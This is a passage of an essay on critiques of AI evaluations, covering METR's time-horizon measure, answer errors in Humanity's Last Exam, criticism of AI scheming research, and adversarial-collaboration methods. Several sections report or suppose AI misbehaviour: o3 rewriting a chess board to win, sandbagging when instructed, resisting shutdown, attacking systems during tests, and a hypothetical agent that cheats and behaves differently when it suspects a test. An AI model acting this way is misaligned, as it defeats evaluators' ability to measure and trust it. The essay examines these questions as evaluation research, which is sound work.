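In January 2026 a METR researcher who led work on the time horizon paper published a list of its limitations. The researcher admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The researcher also accepted that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard.

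The reply on human baselines was more mixed. Top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, which would shorten the task lengths. But METR had left out failed attempts, and counting them would lengthen the tasks. Using the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%. Because these changes would move the estimates in different directions, Witkin's objection doesn't by itself show that the published horizons are too long.

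The author still defended the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six or seven months. Task lengths in the suite varied by a factor of roughly 10,000, so fairly large errors in human completion times would barely change the doubling time. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, had found a weakness in this defence, which was that most of the longest tasks had no human baseline. If METR's estimates for those tasks were consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress had sped up in 2025.

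This is a good defence of the slope over several years. It does little to support the time horizons of individual models, which METR announces one at a time and readers naturally compare.

### What METR changed

METR released a new version of the measure a week later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The top of the interval was now about four times the bottom, down from 11 times.

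However, a smaller share of the longest tasks now had human baselines. METR had timed people on six of the 14 longest tasks in the old suite, but had human times for only five of the 31 in the new one. It had added long tasks in response to the complaint that there were too few, but had estimated most of their lengths.

The repair also made AI progress look faster, contrary to what a sceptic would have expected. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

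It is hard to know how much credit the critics deserve. METR said in its January reply that an update was already planned, and building and checking 73 new tasks takes more than a week. The critics may have raised the priority of the work, but METR doesn't attribute the new version to them.

METR then found a mistake in its own statistics. It had been using regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve, and the penalty made every curve too shallow. Correcting this on 3 March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) followed on 20 March and tested many other choices in the analysis. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, show how much can depend on them:

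| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Counting more tasks as solved shortens the horizon, which looks absurd. Opus 4.6 got a longer horizon partly because it sometimes failed at easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few careless failures there make it shallower. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, its 50% point then moves to longer tasks.

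The correction for errors in human times is less certain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. It added noise to the data, measured how much the horizon grew, and extended that trend backwards to guess what the horizon would be without noise. For the best models, METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

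The test on private tasks most directly addresses the critics' worry about gaming. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when METR removed the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. METR thinks this success was probably genuine, because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. Even so, a handful of tasks accounted for almost five hours of the horizon, as the critics had said could happen.

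Gus Hamilton, from outside METR, proposed one of the alternative curves. He fitted a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to model how long people or machines survive, to METR's data. METR tested it alongside ten other approaches, and it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as METR's own curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. METR found that reasonable choices mostly gave estimates within its existing intervals, but most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. Its headline figures for the strongest models were therefore probably too high, as well as imprecise.

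These repairs kept the measure useful only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August the page had no newer estimates, and Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. The long-run trend is still informative about past progress, but the suite can't reliably rank the stronger models of late 2026.

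### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected from experts. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions and was puzzled by some of them. In July 2025 it reported that many of the answers were wrong. Using human experts and AI tools, it estimated that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only questions in those fields conflicted with published research.

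The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that so many errors could get through because the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted, so anyone who accepted its criticism could switch to those immediately.

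The makers, who had also run a bounty for errors, responded by having experts check the answers again. The revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, a stricter rule that the makers considered close to the one FutureHouse had used. The two sides therefore agreed fairly well about the questions and mostly differed over how much expert disagreement makes an answer wrong.

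Phan and colleagues also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating, and Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* records its launch after the audit. Others started their own repairs. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs may have changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 1,143 repaired questions did not necessarily all have wrong answers.

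Across eight leading models, scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or its answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions hardly changed, roughly a quarter of the questions were faulty. This rough inference is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

The size of the increase warrants some caution. Zhai and colleagues used several leading models to cross-check answers and suggest repairs, and although human experts made the final decisions, the process may still have favoured answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also has an interest in how benchmarks measure its Qwen models. An increase still makes sense, because a wrong answer key mostly penalises models that know the right answer. The original HLE was therefore probably making models look less capable than they were, as weak elicitation does.

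The makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a company that compares AI models, now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. The page gives no reason for the new version, so we can only guess whether the audit influenced it. But FutureHouse's criticism had already led the makers to recheck their answers and publish an error rate.

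### What chimpanzees have to do with scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI criticised research on AI scheming as a whole instead of one measurement. They thought this research was repeating mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach human language to apes.

Early results from teaching chimpanzees sign language looked remarkable. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

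Summerfield and colleagues criticised scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language. A well-known story about GPT-4 shows how anecdotes can mislead. The model supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test designed to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing for it.

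The critics' objection about controls is more important. In one experiment, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly. The models did, and the researchers treated this as a warning about sandbagging, but the models might just have been following instructions. In another experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a powerful program, which is strong evidence of cheating. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. But the researchers' definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which a model can make because it is bad at chess.

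Summerfield and colleagues also suggested a way to separate a model's behaviour from the frightening story around it. Some experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its work at all costs and to allow itself to be shut down. When the model sometimes resists shutdown, researchers report this as a danger. A control version could tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If its answers vary just as often over desserts, the shutdown result may show only that the model handles conflicting instructions inconsistently.

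These are good criticisms of claims about how often models scheme, but they are less damaging to claims about what models can do. An experiment that orders a model to underperform can't show that the model would do so unprompted, but it does show that the model can underperform selectively, which an evaluator needs to know. The researchers who ran one experiment on insider trading had described it as an existence proof, which requires only a single well-documented case.

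Events since 2025 have also weakened the suspicion that models behave badly only in contrived stories. In the incidents that Anthropic and AISI investigated in 2026, models attacked real systems during tests. These attacks don't establish that the models were covertly pursuing their own goals, so experiments still need controls. Some later experiments include them. For example, peralice compared Claude's cheating with and without an added line in the prompt, although there is no evidence that *Lessons from a Chimp* inspired this comparison.

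### Which criticisms the makers could use

Open data made the critics' claims quick to check. A reader with METR's code could show that critics were mostly wrong to suspect that the shortest tasks were creating the whole relationship, though the suspicion was plausible from the graph. Without the data, both sides could have kept arguing about what the graph looked like.

FutureHouse's figure of 29% also gave the makers something definite to answer. They found 18% and could trace much of the difference to a counting rule. Witkin's update of zero gave METR nothing comparable to test. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticised many research groups at once, so no single group was responsible for replying. Its dessert experiment would have been more persuasive if Summerfield and colleagues had run it and reported how often the models wavered.

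Critics who proposed a repair depended less on the maker's goodwill. METR could run Hamilton's curve on its newest models, and users of HLE could adopt FutureHouse's vetted questions without waiting for the official version. But the problems that are easiest to repair are not always the most important. METR believes its biggest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks, which a better curve won't fix. Collecting the missing human baselines would also take more work. The 26 longest tasks without a baseline last eight to 30 hours each, so one successful attempt at each would take between 208 and 780 hours in total, and many attempts would fail.

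Publishing a test's questions can weaken it, because companies can train on them. METR therefore published its results and task lengths but kept about 85% of the tasks private. This let outsiders check its curve, but not whether most of the tasks were fair. When METR prepared its new version, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised another 53, together 40% of the suite, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. Most of those faults were in private tasks that outside critics could not have inspected.

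## Can critics and builders design a deciding test together?

When Nathan Witkin criticised METR's human baselines, a commenter suggested that Witkin write down concrete predictions and take them to METR. Psychologists have developed this idea into a method called adversarial collaboration, which has rules for how opponents should run a study together.

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, called the usual alternative to such collaboration "angry science". He complained that critics tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed, and that hardly anyone concedes a point in reply. He had often been a target of such criticism himself. Gerd Gigerenzer had published his first critique of Kahneman's work 37 years before the lecture and was still criticising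 it.

### How the method works

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol based partly on what had gone wrong in their own collaboration. They believed that the method was new, but soon had to acknowledge in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar. In outline, it works like this:

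1. The two sides state their disagreement in terms both accept, and choose an arbiter they both trust.
2. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes all of this down.
3. The arbiter controls the data and settles arguments about the design.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
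5. They publish a single article with the results and whatever conclusions they share. If they still disagree, each side adds its own comment, and the arbiter limits the length. If one side walks out, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened.

The protocol also asks for deadlines, because delay breeds discord.

One of Kahneman's stories helps explain the insistence on written predictions. Decades earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes, Treisman would explain why it fitted her theory after all. When she tested his theory, he did the same.

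Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain an unwelcome result. It's much easier to find an extra assumption that reconciles your theory with an unexpected result once you've seen the result. People can therefore promise in good faith to accept a test and later decide, also in good faith, that it proved nothing. The arbiter's notes can't prevent this, but they let everyone else see that it happened.

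### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 dispute was about a psychology problem in which participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. Kahneman thought people make it because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist.

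Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the effect, at least when the question asks how many women out of 100 fit a description. "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list. He proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" instead and predicted that the effect would disappear. Kahneman accepted this wording as a fair test and predicted that the effect would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each group of students estimated the number for only one of the descriptions below. The experiments differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, the students also estimated.

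| Average estimate out of 100 women like Linda | Experiment 1: one unrelated category | Experiment 2: none | Experiment 3: five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed a second, which left out the unrelated category, and the effect vanished with his wording. Kahneman proposed a third, with several unrelated categories and an instruction to rank them, and the effect returned. Each follow-up supported the side that had designed it. Neither side had predicted that an apparently irrelevant item on the questionnaire would matter so much.

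Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes overcome the tendency to judge by resemblance. They agreed on little else. Kahneman wrote in his separate comment that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out there. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, and their results for Linda supported Kahneman's side. An ordinary replication could provide this evidence because the joint study had produced a precise question that both sides accepted.

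### Two measures of happiness

A later collaboration is closer to a dispute over an AI evaluation, because two measurement methods had produced different results. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey and reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had used phones to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and collected about 1.7 million answers.

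In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers began by agreeing that both results were valid. They guessed that an unhappy minority stops benefiting from more money while everyone else continues to benefit, and looked for that pattern in Killingsworth's data. They compared people at the same happiness rank within each income level, such as the 15th percentile, instead of comparing averages. At the 15th percentile, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the two slopes were 1.33 and 1.21, so happiness barely levelled off. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

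Both original studies contained a mistake. The Gallup survey allowed only yes-or-no answers, and people with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so it could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish contented people from delighted ones. A saturated AI benchmark fails in the same way. Killingsworth used a better scale but looked only at averages. As income rose, happiness levelled off among the least happy people and rose faster among the happiest, and these two patterns partly cancelled out in the average.

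This is about as good a result as the method can produce, since both sides admitted an error in print and replaced two conflicting conclusions with one. They also admit that they were lucky, because the data already existed and the two studies fitted together unusually neatly. Killingsworth did the analysis himself, which gives less protection than an arbiter would, and Deaton took no part, so he may not agree. All of these effects are also small, with a correlation of only 0.09 between income and average happiness.

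### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate project, which compared two theories of consciousness, had stricter rules and a much harder question. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with frontal areas playing a large role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the cause-and-effect power of a network, and its supporters expected the important activity to be towards the back of the brain.

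Leading supporters of both theories helped choose the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the design in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, and laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data. The 256 participants looked at images for different lengths of time while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of frontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Supporters of the other theory predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasted as long as the image did.

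Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported that the results fitted some predictions of each theory and seriously challenged both. When an image disappeared, the researchers didn't find the frontal burst that global neuronal workspace theory had predicted. They also didn't find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory had predicted.

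The missing burst is better evidence than most null results because the equipment could evidently have picked one up. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) points out that the same frontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, and that other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared. AI evaluators need the same kind of check, since a test that finds no sabotage is weak evidence until it has detected sabotage in a model known to commit it.

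The collaboration didn't prevent a public fight over whether integrated information theory was science at all, which broke out after the team announced its first results in 2023. Some researchers called the theory pseudoscience. Supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Kahneman, who advised the project, had predicted that theorists in such projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously.

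They had some room to do so legitimately. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in Nautilus, notes that the predictions concerned where and when brain activity occurs and did not test the core claims of either theory. Seth considers this limitation necessary for comparing such different theories, but it means a theorist can keep the theory even if its prediction fails. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests of both theories in monkeys and mice. Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, is a co-author.

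### An agreed measure without an agreed threshold

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the political extremes are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together supporters of all three views. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded any that a team member considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

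Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of each and rated it again. The team had tested the statements beforehand to balance left-appealing and right-appealing ones, and a moderator with no published stake in the dispute analysed the data. In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives moved 17.7. In the combined data, a one standard deviation increase in self-described conservatism was associated with about 0.6 to 1.0 points less movement, and the same increase in political extremity with 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

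Everyone accepted these numbers, but they had not agreed before seeing the results how large a difference would have to be to matter, because they considered any cut-off arbitrary. Bowes and colleagues then had to acknowledge that people who believe conservatives are more rigid could read the findings as support, and so could people who believe both sides are alike.

That may be tolerable in political psychology, where the team could recommend studying when people are rigid instead of who is, but a company still has to decide whether to release its model. METR and Mowshowitz ran into the same problem when OpenAI and Anthropic didn't publish which scores would have changed their conclusions. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is much easier to agree on one before either side knows which of them it will favour.

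### What the adversaries say

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

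Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project, but when asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none. Most thought the result was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. Participants advised choosing an opponent who is willing to learn, finding a neutral arbiter and writing everything down. They also advised including junior researchers, who have less invested in the old theories. Arbiters sometimes had to pause heated meetings or negotiate with the two sides in separate email threads.

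This sample is biased in the method's favour. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had started a collaboration and abandoned it replied. Tetlock and Clark are also prominent advocates of the method. Satisfaction among people who finished is weak evidence of how many pairs of opponents could finish, and people who suspect that their theory is wrong may never agree to start. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting someone close to the theory's main proponent to represent it, because that person has less to lose.

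AI may make the negotiation easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to work on a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the competing claims from the literature, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered experiments, with the plans recorded publicly beforehand. People overestimated most when the faces also belonged to a minority in their own community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison group without AI, so we don't know whether the models helped. In disputes about AI evaluations, a model from the builder's own company would also be hard to accept as a neutral assistant.

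### Forecasting an AI catastrophe

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on the risk from AI. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, who were all specialists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, and the other two were specialists.

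The concerned group and the sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and revising their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion contributed less to these small changes than it seems. Three of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

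Laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the result very well. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had dangerous autonomous abilities, including the ability to avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%. The question was also vague. One reader pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean renting servers for spare copies or the far harder task of breaking into secure computing centres.

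Most of the disagreement was about things nobody could check by 2030. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These differences reflected more general outlooks. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the concerned group thought of the species that died out after humans arrived.

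The gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% shrank when the question covered the next thousand years and counted very low human well-being or a large fall in population as well as extinction. On that question, the sceptics' median estimate of severe harm from AI was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Both groups made their estimates within weeks of GPT-4's release, so the figures are now dated.

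This collaboration was about forecasts and included no experiment that could have shown either side to be wrong. Disputes about a particular evaluation should be easier to settle, since the builder and the critic can run the test again a week later.

### If nobody changes their mind

Kahneman came to expect that few adversaries would be persuaded. He thought the benefit went to onlookers, who can watch one side refine its theory while the other makes more and more excuses. His example was behavioural priming, the claim that subtle cues can change how people act, such as thoughts of old age making them walk more slowly. Researchers in the field never conceded when others failed to reproduce their results, but graduate students learned that it was too risky to build a career on.

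The example shows that a field can move on without its leaders, but this field moved because of failed replications, many of which the priming researchers deeply resented. The example isn't evidence that joint studies persuade onlookers better than hostile ones do. Isch and colleagues asked the adversaries, not readers, about their beliefs, and readers are the people joint studies are supposed to benefit.

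In *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025), Ceci, Clark, Jussim and Williams reply that a theory falls when the wider community abandons it, whatever its proponents say, and that a structured comparison gives the community something better to judge. They acknowledge that the method's promise is "still largely theoretical", and they want later studies to check whether its results are more valid. They also argue that the tests themselves should be better, because each side has a strong motive to look for faults in the other's claim.

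This idea of severe testing comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A claim passes a severe test only if the data fit it and the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. Mayo (2025) warns that flexible methods make it easy to find an impressive effect that isn't real. Suppose a critic tries 20 versions of a prompt on a model that behaves the same under all of them, and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the critic publishes only that one, the data fit the accusation, but the procedure would usually have produced an accusation even with no real effect.

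Preregistration helps with this problem because readers can see all 20 attempts, but it doesn't make anyone choose a difficult test. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your enemies close*, argue that researchers can follow every rule of open science and still define their terms in a way that protects a favourite theory. An opponent on the team would object to such definitions. Kahneman's three experimental collaborations with opponents all ended messily, with wrong predictions on both sides. He eventually decided that this was a good sign, because theorists unconsciously pick experiments that are likely to suit them, and their opponents had pushed for the embarrassing ones.

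Mayo (2025), in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, supports adversarial collaboration but doesn't expect it to produce agreement either. She thinks it benefits sceptical members of the public, who can see how fragile a claim is before they rely on it. Some statisticians think they can capture severity without the error rates her definition requires, and she has invited them to an adversarial collaboration on that question.

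Vetoes weaken the argument from severity, because an opponent can demand a harder test but either side can also reject one. Bowes and colleagues discarded 43 of their 44 measures, so their conclusion covers only one kind of rigidity. The Cogitate predictions did not test the core of either theory. A test that both sides accept is probably fair, but it may miss the part of the claim that the critic cared about most. The joint article should therefore list the tests that each side rejected, with reasons, so that others can run them.

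Collaboration can also be too slow for AI. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein took six or seven years to write a joint paper on expert intuition, and Cogitate published its results more than two years after its protocol. METR's enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated within weeks of its release. The Forecasting Research Institute completed a collaboration in eight weeks, so faster ones are possible, but collaborating is more worthwhile for a method that evaluators will reuse than for one model's score.

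### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a builder tests an AI agent on programming tasks that sometimes give it an opportunity to cheat. The newest model cheats in 4% of runs. The builder concludes that the model is honest enough to release. A critic answers that the test is invalid because the model can tell it is being tested.

The critic and the builder first have to agree on what would make the test "invalid", because they could argue about the word indefinitely. The builder's case for release holds as long as the model cheats in no more than 9% of ordinary tasks. They therefore agree to call the test invalid if it understates the rate of cheating in ordinary use by more than 5 percentage points.

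For the comparison, the critic and builder take 1,000 tasks from the test and rebuild each one from records of real work, with nothing artificial left in it. They do this instead of adding a line to the prompt, as peralice did, because the extra line could also hint at what the test measures. The model attempts both versions of every task once. An arbiter both sides trust runs the study and holds the data. The builder predicts a gap of less than 2 points between the two versions, and the critic predicts at least 10.

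Before the study, the critic and builder try to anticipate how each might explain away an unwelcome result. If the gap in cheating between the two versions is large, the builder might argue that the realistic tasks offered better opportunities to cheat. An older model that rarely suspects a test therefore attempts both versions too, and should cheat about equally often in each. If the gap is small, the critic might argue that the model recognised the realistic version as a test but didn't say so. This is a reasonable worry, because models can now work out a lot without writing it down. The arbiter will therefore look for suspicion in the model's internal states as well as its written reasoning, and both signs must fall by at least half in the realistic version. Finally, they include a model deliberately trained to cheat only when it thinks nobody is testing it, to check that the study can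 detect a gap at all.

They sign the following rule before the first run:

| Result (gap = realistic rate minus test rate) | What both agree it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies between −5 and 5 points | Awareness doesn't distort this test enough to matter | The builder keeps the conclusion and the critic drops the objection for this model |
| The whole interval is above 5 | The test makes the model look too safe | The builder withdraws the conclusion and repairs the test |
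| The whole interval is below −5 | The test makes the model look too dangerous | The builder keeps the conclusion but repairs the test |
| The interval includes 5 or −5 | The question is still open | Each side designs one more experiment |
| Suspicion doesn't fall enough, or either comparison model gives the wrong result | The study failed | Neither side claims a win, and they rebuild the tasks |

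If the model cheats in 4% of test runs and 5% of realistic ones, the gap is 1 percentage point. Assuming the runs are independent, the 95% interval is 1 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/1000 + 0.05 × 0.95/1000) × 100, or −0.8 to 2.8 points, and the builder wins. If the realistic rate is 12%, the gap is 8 points and the interval is 5.6 to 10.4. The critic predicted too large a gap but still wins, because the rule depends on the threshold, not on whose guess was closer.

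The number of tasks matters as much as the wording of the rule. With 200 tasks instead of 1,000, the same rates of 4% and 5% would give an interval from −3.1 to 5.1 points. The test would then not have settled the argument, even though the builder was right about the model.

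## Would other analysts reach the same conclusion from the same data?

The rule in that example works only if everyone counts cheating the same way. One reader might count every run in which the model opened a file it had been told to ignore, while another might count only the runs in which it used what it found there. The builder's 4% could become 2% or 7% with the same transcripts.

A many-analysts study measures how much analysts' choices affect the results. Each team analyses the same data as it thinks best, so any differences between their answers must come from the analysts.

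This differs from a replication, in which researchers collect new data and analyse them the same way as the original study. A replication can show that the first result was a fluke of the sample, but it repeats any questionable choice in the analysis. It also differs from a multiverse analysis, in which one team lists the reasonable options at each step and runs every combination. Six steps with three options each would give 729 analyses. METR did a small, partial version of this when it tested different curves and task sets for its time horizon.

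A multiverse analysis is easier to organise than a many-analysts study and covers more combinations of choices, but only of choices that one team thought of. It also gives an unusual combination the same weight as a common one. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) describe a many-analysts study as a multiverse analysis weighted by how often analysts make each choice.

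### Red cards, brain scans and immigration

In the best-known early study of this question, published by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues in 2018, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). Counting teams this way can exaggerate the disagreement, since two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. But the teams' estimates also varied, from slightly negative to strongly positive.

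Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same set of brain scans and nine yes-or-no questions about which regions were active during a decision task. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the scans in the same way. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. The shares ranged from about 6% to 84%, and five of the nine were between 22% and 37%. If a third of teams answer yes to a question, two teams picked at random will disagree about 44% of the time.

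In the third study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried hardest to explain the disagreement. They asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used the same international survey and submitted 1,253 statistical models with numerical results. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data couldn't test it.

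Breznau and colleagues found no sign that incompetence or bias explained the differences. They had surveyed the researchers about their expertise, their attitudes to immigration and whether they believed the hypothesis, and none of these predicted the results. They had also recorded the choices each team made, but everything they recorded still left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Since the data were the same, the choices must in principle account for nearly all of the variation, but there were too many of them, in too many combinations, for a statistical model to separate their effects.

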